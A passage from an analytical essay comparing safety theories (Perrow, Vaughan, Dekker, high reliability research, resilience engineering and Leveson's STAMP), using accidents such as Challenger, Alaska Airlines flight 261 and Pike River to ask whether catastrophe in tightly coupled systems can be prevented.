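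The two theories may be best understood as covering different stretches of time. Perrow explains why a crew cannot work out what is happening once several things have failed, and Dekker explains how those things got into such poor condition. Three Mile Island has some of both, because the plant had kept running for weeks with a leaking relief valve before the accident.

### Power at NASA

Perrow also objects to the part of the drift story that comes from Vaughan. In the afterword he added to *Normal Accidents* in 1999, he argued that the Challenger launch showed managers exercising power more than it showed a group coming to accept danger as normal. What happened the night before the launch supports him, since Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, who had not accepted the danger as normal.

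Vaughan started from an official account in which production pressure, broken rules and a cover-up seemed to point to "amorally calculating managers". She rejected it and attributed the accident to mistake, not misconduct. Her best evidence comes from the earlier flights, when engineers helped to accept the O-ring damage, apparently without being forced to. On the night before the accident, they were therefore arguing partly against their own record.

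Vaughan doesn't leave power out either. *System Effects*, her work on both shuttle accidents, places normalization of deviance in one of three connected layers of NASA's organization, and her wider account of the agency's culture includes production pressure and allegiance to hierarchy. Power seems to explain the night before the Challenger launch better than normalization does, but normalization explains why the engineers' case was so hard to win by then.

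Perrow's objection is a bigger problem for Dekker. Dekker knows the issue. In *Global Concept* (2019), his short history of safety theories for the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, he lists the avoidance of any mention of power among the criticisms of "safety culture". But in his own account of drift, he describes scarcity and competition mainly as pressures that act on everyone, including regulators. He writes much less about who sets the budget or who could have refused to work within it. Haavik makes a related complaint about the whole field. One of Perrow's central conclusions was political, that society should consider doing without some technologies, and Haavik thinks safety researchers have taken it less seriously than anything else Perrow wrote.

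### Reliable parts and safe systems

Dekker admired high reliability organizations early on. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), he praised them for studying the gap between written procedures and what people really do. When the US Navy put heavier and more capable aircraft on its carriers, no manual explained how to fit them into the existing routines, so the crews had to work it out at sea.

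He contrasted this with an airliner that caught fire near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. The co-pilot suggested a rapid descent and dumping fuel early, but the captain wanted to go through the checklists for smoke and fire first. The fire spread, the aircraft crashed and all 229 people aboard died. Dekker did not simply blame the captain, because neither pilot could tell how bad the fire was or whether a quick landing would work, and if they had abandoned the checklists and crashed, people would have blamed them for that instead. He concluded that organizations should train people to judge when to depart from a procedure, and cited high reliability organizations as places that already planned for surprise.

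In a 2022 chapter, Dekker, Verena Zimmermann and David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, recount that the high reliability researchers had expected people in hazardous jobs to think of safety as avoiding errors and incidents. The researchers found that people hardly thought of it this way, and saw it more as a continuous activity of exchanging information, checking one another and preparing for the next surprise. Dekker and his co-authors therefore describe safety as something an organization does rather than something it has.

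They also separate safety from reliability. Engineers measure a part's reliability by how often it fails to do its stated job. Whether the part is safe depends on what surrounds it, so reliable parts are enough to make a system safe only if they fail independently and interact only in the ways the designer foresaw. A crew can also limit the harm when parts fail. In July 1989 an engine on United Airlines flight 232 broke apart and its fragments cut all three hydraulic lines. The crew could no longer move the control surfaces, but they worked out how to steer by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 185 people, most of those aboard, survived the landing at Sioux City.

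For these reasons they say that the label "high reliability" grew "increasingly at odds with the findings this school produced". This is only partly right. Weick used "reliability" to mean getting a stable result by varying what one does, which is close to what they call resilience. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019) point out in *HRO and RE* that operators in many high reliability organizations avoid any condition they have not already analysed, and may follow procedures strictly. Ordinary, repetitive reliability seems to be a large part of how those organizations stay safe.

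Dekker and his co-authors say in the chapter that safety is not something out there that the right instrument could measure, and that counts of errors and incidents generally predict little. This is another difficulty for the high reliability school, which they praise, because the Berkeley group identified its organizations by counting failures relative to activity. If such counts are a poor guide to safety, there is less reason to think the carriers were unusually safe to begin with.

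They present resilience engineering as "a kind of action agenda" for high reliability research. Resilience engineering took shape under that name in the early 2000s, mostly among specialists in human factors and systems engineering. Its members study how people adjust to situations nobody planned for, and try to strengthen that ability. The agenda turns the findings about high reliability organizations into questions for any organization. Does it treat past success as proof it is safe? When another unit has an accident, do people look for reasons it could not happen to them? How much does the work people do differ from the work managers imagine?

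They illustrate the first question with an example from Weick. Naskapi hunters in Canada heated a caribou's shoulder bone until it cracked, then hunted in the direction of the cracks. Because past success did not decide where they went next, they did not exhaust one area, and the animals could not get used to them. An airline can't choose its maintenance intervals this way, but Alaska Airlines did the opposite of the hunters and used a lack of recorded trouble as a reason to extend its intervals further.

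### The charge against mindfulness

Three years before that chapter, Dekker had been much less friendly. In his history for the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, he argues that almost every safety theory of the past century began by trying to improve the system and ended by asking individuals to try harder. Human factors research, for instance, began by fitting machines to people, but investigators could later use its vocabulary to blame dead crews for "loss of situation awareness". He thinks high reliability research has followed the same pattern, because once its followers talk about mindfulness, they can explain any accident by saying that someone should have paid attention earlier.

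He makes this charge briefly and without citing a case. It also applies more to how people might use the idea than to what Weick and Sutcliffe meant, since their five habits belong to groups and depend on arrangements such as job rotation and cross-checks. But the danger is real, because after an accident investigators can nearly always find a signal that someone missed.

Dekker also doubts that experts can escape the pressures around them. He wrote in 2004 that decision making based on technical expertise alone "is probably an illusion". After the Columbia accident, NASA's mission managers admitted that the analysis they had used to justify continuing to fly was "lousy". Dekker argues that schedules and budgets had influenced which data people collected and what they reported as an anomaly, so the pressure had affected the experts' judgment before they began their analysis. According to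 the reader's notes, he made the same point in 2011 against the high reliability principle of deferring to expertise. If he is right, giving a decision to the person who knows most will not help much when that person has absorbed everyone else's idea of what is normal.

A study that Haavik and colleagues describe gives this doubt some support. In 2006, Peter Madsen and others reported on a children's intensive care unit that gave its bedside nurses more training and more authority to make decisions. Death rates fell while the unit was changing, though one unit cannot show that the nurses' authority caused the fall. The unit's leaders had to work hard to protect the new arrangement from the rest of the hospital, and the unit eventually went back to its old ways. Madsen's group pointed out that the first high reliability studies had looked at organizations such as aircraft carriers, which have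 natural protection from outside pressure. The case suggests that deferring to expertise depends on protection that few organizations have.

The praise and the criticism are consistent up to a point, because the praise is mostly for what people do before anything goes wrong, while the criticism is about how others explain an accident afterwards. Someone can think it useful to watch for weak signals and still find that "they missed a signal" explains very little.

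But the 2022 chapter does not apply these reservations consistently. It describes the five habits without mentioning the risk of blame, and it advises people making risky judgments to "defer to those with technical expertise". That is hard to reconcile with Dekker's view of experts, although the advice to bring in outsiders and listen to minority opinions reduces the conflict. Another item on the agenda is "the courage to say no". Dekker and colleagues want organizations to give real authority and support to the person who says no. Still, after an accident it would be very easy to ask who had lacked the courage, and resilience engineering would then have shifted attention from the system to the individual in the same way. Dekker seems to be aware of this, since he wrote in 2019 that resilience engineering was itself vulnerable to a moral trap, as well as a reductionist and a normative one.

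### Whether resilience engineering is different

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that supporters of resilience engineering present it as new, although it is hard to see how it differs from high reliability theory. Haavik observes that they have offered few factual arguments in reply, and he calls the dispute a silent debate.

Haavik and colleagues think the two schools do differ, but more in the questions they ask than in their answers. Weick called safety a "dynamic non-event", because people keep making adjustments and, as a result, nothing happens. Hollnagel prefers to call it a dynamic event, since nobody can count things that do not happen. If a task goes wrong once in 10,000 times, he says, there are 9,999 successes to learn from. Haavik and his co-authors concede that Hollnagel's definition is little more than a play on words, but they think it reflects a real difference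 in what researchers look at. High reliability researchers pay more attention to an organization's structure and culture, while resilience engineers pay more attention to how people do everyday work.

A deeper disagreement is about where success comes from. High reliability researchers ask what exceptional organizations do that others do not. Resilience engineers think that the same everyday adjustments produce both good and bad outcomes. Dekker clearly sides with the resilience engineers, because in his account of drift, the habits that made an organization successful later get it into trouble. In 2003 he cited research suggesting that departures from procedure can be about as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. If this holds generally, an investigator who finds that rules were broken before a crash has not yet explained the crash. It would also make the Berkeley studies' lack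 of a comparison group more of a problem, since failed organizations may have had many of the same habits.

Studying success is also difficult, because a researcher who watches normal work needs some idea of what could go wrong to decide which parts of that work matter for safety. Haavik and his co-authors mention the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Just before the blowout in 2010, senior managers had come to celebrate the rig's good record on occupational accidents, which was a real success but gave no information about the well.

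They also describe high reliability research as more prescriptive than resilience engineering, and as more appealing to managers. This contrast fits Hollnagel better than Dekker, whose 2022 chapter is full of advice to managers and regulators. Their contrast over variation fits Dekker well. High reliability organizations often try to limit variation, whereas Dekker and other resilience engineers want people to have a wide range of responses because they face such varied situations. Flight 261 suggests that an airline needs both consistent procedures and people who can depart from them. If mechanics had followed the greasing procedure exactly every time, the nut would probably not have worn out. But the lead mechanic who questioned the order to replace it was following the rules on wear, and someone needed to ask whether those rules still made sense.

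## Can catastrophe in tightly coupled technologies be prevented?

Proper greasing would probably have saved flight 261. Perrow could agree with that and still hold that catastrophes are inevitable, because "preventable" can mean three things: that someone could have stopped a particular accident, that an industry can lower its accident rate, or that it can remove the risk altogether. Inquiries usually establish the first, since someone could nearly always have done something differently, but this doesn't show that the industry can remove the risk altogether.

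Perrow's claim that catastrophe will come "sooner or later" is compatible with a tenfold gain in safety. Suppose an industry runs 400 plants for 25 years, or 10,000 plant-years, and each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe in any year. The chance that every plant escapes is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. If better design and management cut the yearly risk to 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 10%. Over 250 years at that lower risk, it would again be about 63%.

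The calculation assumes that every plant has the same risk every year and that accidents are independent. Real plants share designs, suppliers and regulators, so a hidden fault at one may well exist at others. For the same average risk, shared faults tend to make it more likely that the industry has either no catastrophes or several. Drift would violate the assumption of constant risk, because a plant could become more dangerous while its safety record stayed clean.

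Vaughan accepts that the accident rate can fall but denies that the risk can disappear. In a passage from her Challenger book that Dekker and colleagues quote in their 2022 chapter, she writes that while good management and organizational design "may reduce accidents in certain systems, they can never prevent them", because social forces that are hard to identify and control affect what people notice and how they interpret it. The history of one agency can't prove that accidents will always remain possible. But hardly anyone in this debate claims that all accidents can be prevented, and the real dispute is about how far the rate can fall and by what means. Even the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who is much more optimistic than Perrow, says in *Safety III* (2020) that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who thought everything could be foreseen and prevented.

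### Dekker's remedies

In his 2013 chapter, Dekker writes that drift "does not mean that failure is inevitable, or that all risk is unmanageable", and later that "complex systems cannot in principle be regulated". These statements are easier to reconcile once we know that he uses regulation to mean holding particular parameters within limits, based on a complete description of how the system should work. He thinks nobody can write such a description, because the organization keeps changing. When inspectors find a gap between the rules and the work, they usually press people to follow the rules, even if the rules are out of date.

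Dekker would prefer a regulator that changes along with the organization and works out where else each small step might lead. This is still regulation in the ordinary sense, so his claim is less drastic than it sounds. I also think he underrates simple rules. Alaska Airlines dropped one such rule, a limit on flight hours between wear checks, which could be enforced without a complete description of the airline. But the FAA approved a longer maintenance interval on thin evidence, and Dekker's kind of regulator would have asked what the change might do to the jackscrew.

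Dekker's remedies follow from his account of drift. He says managers should feel uncomfortable when they hear that the business is getting faster, better and cheaper, because the savings may have come from cutting its slack. But slack is hard to fund. Dekker and colleagues want organizations to have the resources and authority to invest more in safety when it seems least affordable, which is also when managers will be most reluctant to do so.

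Dekker also sees an opportunity in the small steps that make drift hard to notice. Small decisions are easier to reverse than big ones, and people are less defensive about them. He suggests treating each step as an experiment. This is sensible, but an experiment is only useful if someone looks at the result. Alaska Airlines lengthened its greasing intervals in small, reversible steps, and it learned almost nothing from them because nobody was tracking the wear.

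Outsiders can question what insiders take for granted, and Dekker and colleagues add that rotating staff brings in new views without anyone having to rebel. They warn that a majority can always produce reasons why a dissenter has misunderstood the situation, and that the people who know about a problem often rank too low to act on it. So they want someone with the authority, credibility and resources to say no. They do not say how often that person should use the authority. An organization could not meet its commitments if it gave up production at every uncertain warning, but it would run more risk than it realized if it explained every warning away.

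English hospitals provide some evidence that noticing a problem is not enough to prevent harm. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, a 2024 paper on using patients' views to detect drift, describes repeated failures in maternity services despite warnings from families and staff. At the children's heart surgery unit in Bristol, several whistleblowers raised concerns, but nobody acted on them. The paper attributes the deaths of 30 to 35 children between 1991 and 1995 to the unit's failings. These cases support giving dissenters real authority, although they do not show how well this works when a hospital tries it.

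The last remedy is to monitor the safety monitoring. An organization should keep testing whether its ideas about risk still match its operations, and Dekker and colleagues want regulators to do the same with their own ideas. For example, a review of how Alaska checked jackscrew wear could have revealed how unreliable its measurements were.

There is little direct evidence that any of this reduces accidents. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) is a position paper attacking the "New View" of safety, a label Dekker and others have used for their approach. It says that no peer-reviewed empirical evidence shows whether any of the New View's propositions are valid. It also says that the New View has no practical methods of its own and relies on traditional ones to solve real problems. The closest thing to a trial is the change that Madsen's group studied, in only one children's intensive care unit.

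Better evidence about catastrophes would be very hard to get. Suppose 100 plants adopted Dekker's remedies, and the remedies cut each plant's yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The chance that all 100 would go 25 years without a catastrophe would be about 98%, but it would have been 78% without the remedies. Researchers would need to measure something more common, but Dekker and colleagues distrust counts of errors and minor incidents. Physical margins, such as how fast a part is wearing, look more promising.

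### Leveson's case for designed constraints

Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks Perrow gave up too early. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents, and that backups can increase it. But they say Perrow argues as though backups were the only way to make such systems safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, separate parts that affect one another, or shape connectors so that the wrong ones don't fit together. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every cause of sinking.

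This is a little unfair to Perrow, who recommended looser coupling and smaller installations himself. Leveson and colleagues have a stronger objection when they criticize him for rating whole industries at once. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry much faster than those of some other designs, so coupling in a nuclear plant is partly the designer's choice. Leveson and colleagues admit that simpler, more loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. How much efficiency to give up is therefore a political question as well as an engineering one, and Perrow would agree.

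Not all of their counterexamples work. Perrow lists chemical plants separately from manufacturing, in the most dangerous part of his chart, but they cite the many accidents at refineries and chemical plants as evidence against his putting manufacturing in the safest part.

They are just as critical of high reliability research, because they think its cases were too easy. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers decoupled it by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The Berkeley group watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flying in bad weather with few consequences. Both technologies had also changed slowly, so people understood them well. Most companies have to make money from something other than safety, often with technology that is still changing.

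The lowest-ranking sailor's famous authority to stop flight operations seems less impressive given that the sailor can only move the system towards a safe state. With few other aircraft around, calling off a landing is almost always safe. It may be unsafe at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and no individual pilot had the information to avoid this. This weakens the Berkeley group's answer to Perrow's dilemma about central control and local discretion, because the dilemma is hardest to resolve where a local decision can endanger something elsewhere.

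Leveson's alternative, called STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first state constraints that the system must not violate, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then work out who or what enforces each constraint, from the machine up to the legislature, and what information each controller needs. They also look for pressures that could weaken these controls over time. An accident can happen without any part breaking. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software both worked as specified. The legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as a sign of landing and shut down the engines.

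STAMP can also describe drift in terms that someone could act on. Dulac and colleagues analyse an outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had earlier closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that took over did not have to report bacterial contamination to the relevant ministries. Anyone who had mapped the flow of information before the closure could have seen that the ministries would no longer be warned of contamination, though the researchers drew their own map only after the outbreak.

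They therefore reach a different conclusion from Dekker's. They follow Rasmussen in saying that organizations adapt in a particular direction under pressure, so the change "should be predictable and potentially controllable". One of their suggestions, which is close to the regulation Dekker distrusts, is that an outside body should enforce safety standards so that budget and schedule pressures cannot weaken a safety programme.

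Leveson's *Safety III*, which mainly criticizes Hollnagel, also rejects applying complexity theory to engineered systems. She says the theory was created to describe natural systems in which independent agents arrange themselves spontaneously, in ways we do not fully understand, whereas aircraft do not rearrange themselves. She adds that people also design many social systems, including aviation regulation and company management structures, and that we can usually predict how a designed system will behave as a whole.

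Dekker would accept this about the aircraft, which he calls complicated rather than complex. On regulation, the jackscrew case gives each of them some support. The nut wore out through a combination of committees, flying hours and night-time greasing that nobody designed, although people had designed the review boards and working groups. Dekker describes that combination better. But a rule requiring mechanics to record every wear reading would have supplied much of the missing information, and someone could have written it without predicting anything.

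The evidence for Leveson's approach is also limited. Her group modelled a NASA exploration programme and found that trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2% while making the design much less safe. That is a useful warning, but it depends on the model. The best real example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme to keep its submarines from flooding. Leveson and colleagues report that the programme had gone 45 years without losing a submarine through a failure of the hull. They also warn that copying it elsewhere may not work, because SUBSAFE has a narrow purpose and the Navy has no competitors.

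### Whether safety has a limit

Dekker and colleagues give another reason to doubt that more traditional control will help aviation. They quote René Amalberti, a French safety researcher, who argued in 2001 that progress levels off at around 5 × 10⁻⁷ disastrous accidents per "safety unit", or one in two million. He wrote that no system of people and machines had ever crossed this limit, and that near it new solutions tend to have "devious effects".

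If Amalberti's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is per flight, an industry making 40 million flights a year would have about 20 disasters a year at that limit. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents on roughly that many flights in 2024. That is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, a third of Amalberti's figure, and the rate per flight hour would be lower. Airlines therefore seem to have gone below his limit. Progress may still level off at a lower rate, and these figures don't show that the rate can reach zero.

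Amalberti's argument also limits where Dekker's remedies are needed. As Dekker and colleagues describe it, rules, incident reports and more reliable parts still make moderately safe activities much safer. Amalberti includes the chemical industry, driving and charter flights in this group. In these activities, the same problems appear in minor incidents and in accidents, so people can learn about accidents from incidents. If he is right, many hazardous industries could become much safer by ordinary means.

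### Whether the theories can be tested

In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow concedes that he may have rated some technologies on his chart of complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. If so, the chart cannot also explain those accidents. He proposed trying it on new systems with stricter definitions, and Leveson and colleagues would rate particular designs instead of industries. A fair test would compare plants with similar hazards to see whether the more complex and tightly coupled ones have more system accidents per year of operation.

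The claim that catastrophe is inevitable is much harder to test because it has no deadline. In the example of 400 plants at the lower risk, there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe in 25 years, and Perrow could still be right if that happened.

High reliability research has the opposite difficulty, because it identifies its organizations by their success. Roberts counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that one can imagine a dangerous operation failing at any second, so an organization could have an accident every day and still qualify. If an organization counted as reliable did have a catastrophe, its admirers could say that it had stopped being reliable.

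To test the theory properly, researchers would have to choose organizations by their habits and then wait to see which failed. Following the same organization through a change would also help. Leveson and colleagues suggest comparing aircraft carriers in peace and war, but Dulac and colleagues could find no statistics for this comparison. One of their two examples of combat stress, the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner, involved a cruiser, not a carrier.

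Drift may be the hardest of the three to test. Dekker says that all open systems drift. If so, an investigator would find drift at a safe organization too, and finding it before a disaster is not evidence that it caused the disaster. Counting departures from the rules does not solve this problem. According to Dulac and colleagues, the space shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, each allowing it to fly with a problem that engineers had not fully resolved. The number was alarming, but no one could have told from it that the O-rings or the foam would lead to disaster.

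In *The stratified and dialectical anatomy of organizational resilience*, Grotan (2011) calls concepts such as practical drift and normalization of deviance powerful metaphors for explaining organizational failure. He also relays a warning that normal operations are extremely difficult to study, because the clues are fuzzier or missing when there has been no accident. For drift to be more than a metaphor, a researcher would have to say in advance which departures are dangerous and show that organizations with more of them lose more of their safety margin or have more accidents.

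A methane explosion at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand killed 29 men in November 2010. Richard Logan, a management researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and his co-authors recently studied how the mine's managers thought in the years before the explosion. According to Scimex's *'Illusion of certainty' means more Pike Rivers are likely* (2025), they found that safety training, auditors and well-qualified staff had not been enough to prevent the disaster, and might have given managers an "illusion of certainty". This resembles Dekker's point about protective structures. The researchers conclude that the same failures could happen at any other organization.

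That is a lot to infer from one mine. Logan's earlier work on the disaster, described in Victoria University of Wellington's *Pike River management 'blind' to risks* (2022), used witness accounts and 6,000 pages of transcripts from the official inquiry, all from after the explosion. He concluded that three senior decision-makers were "completely blindsided", but also says that such organizations often contain a group who see things quite differently.

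Some of the problems at Pike River were visible at the time, and some may not have been the result of drift. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, the inquiry's findings included gas sensors that did not work, poor methane drainage, warnings that nobody acted on and a regulator that failed to inspect the mine effectively. They also included flawed electrical and ventilation design, which could have made the mine dangerous without any drift. To find out whether overconfidence made the difference, researchers would need to know how managers were thinking at mines that did not explode.
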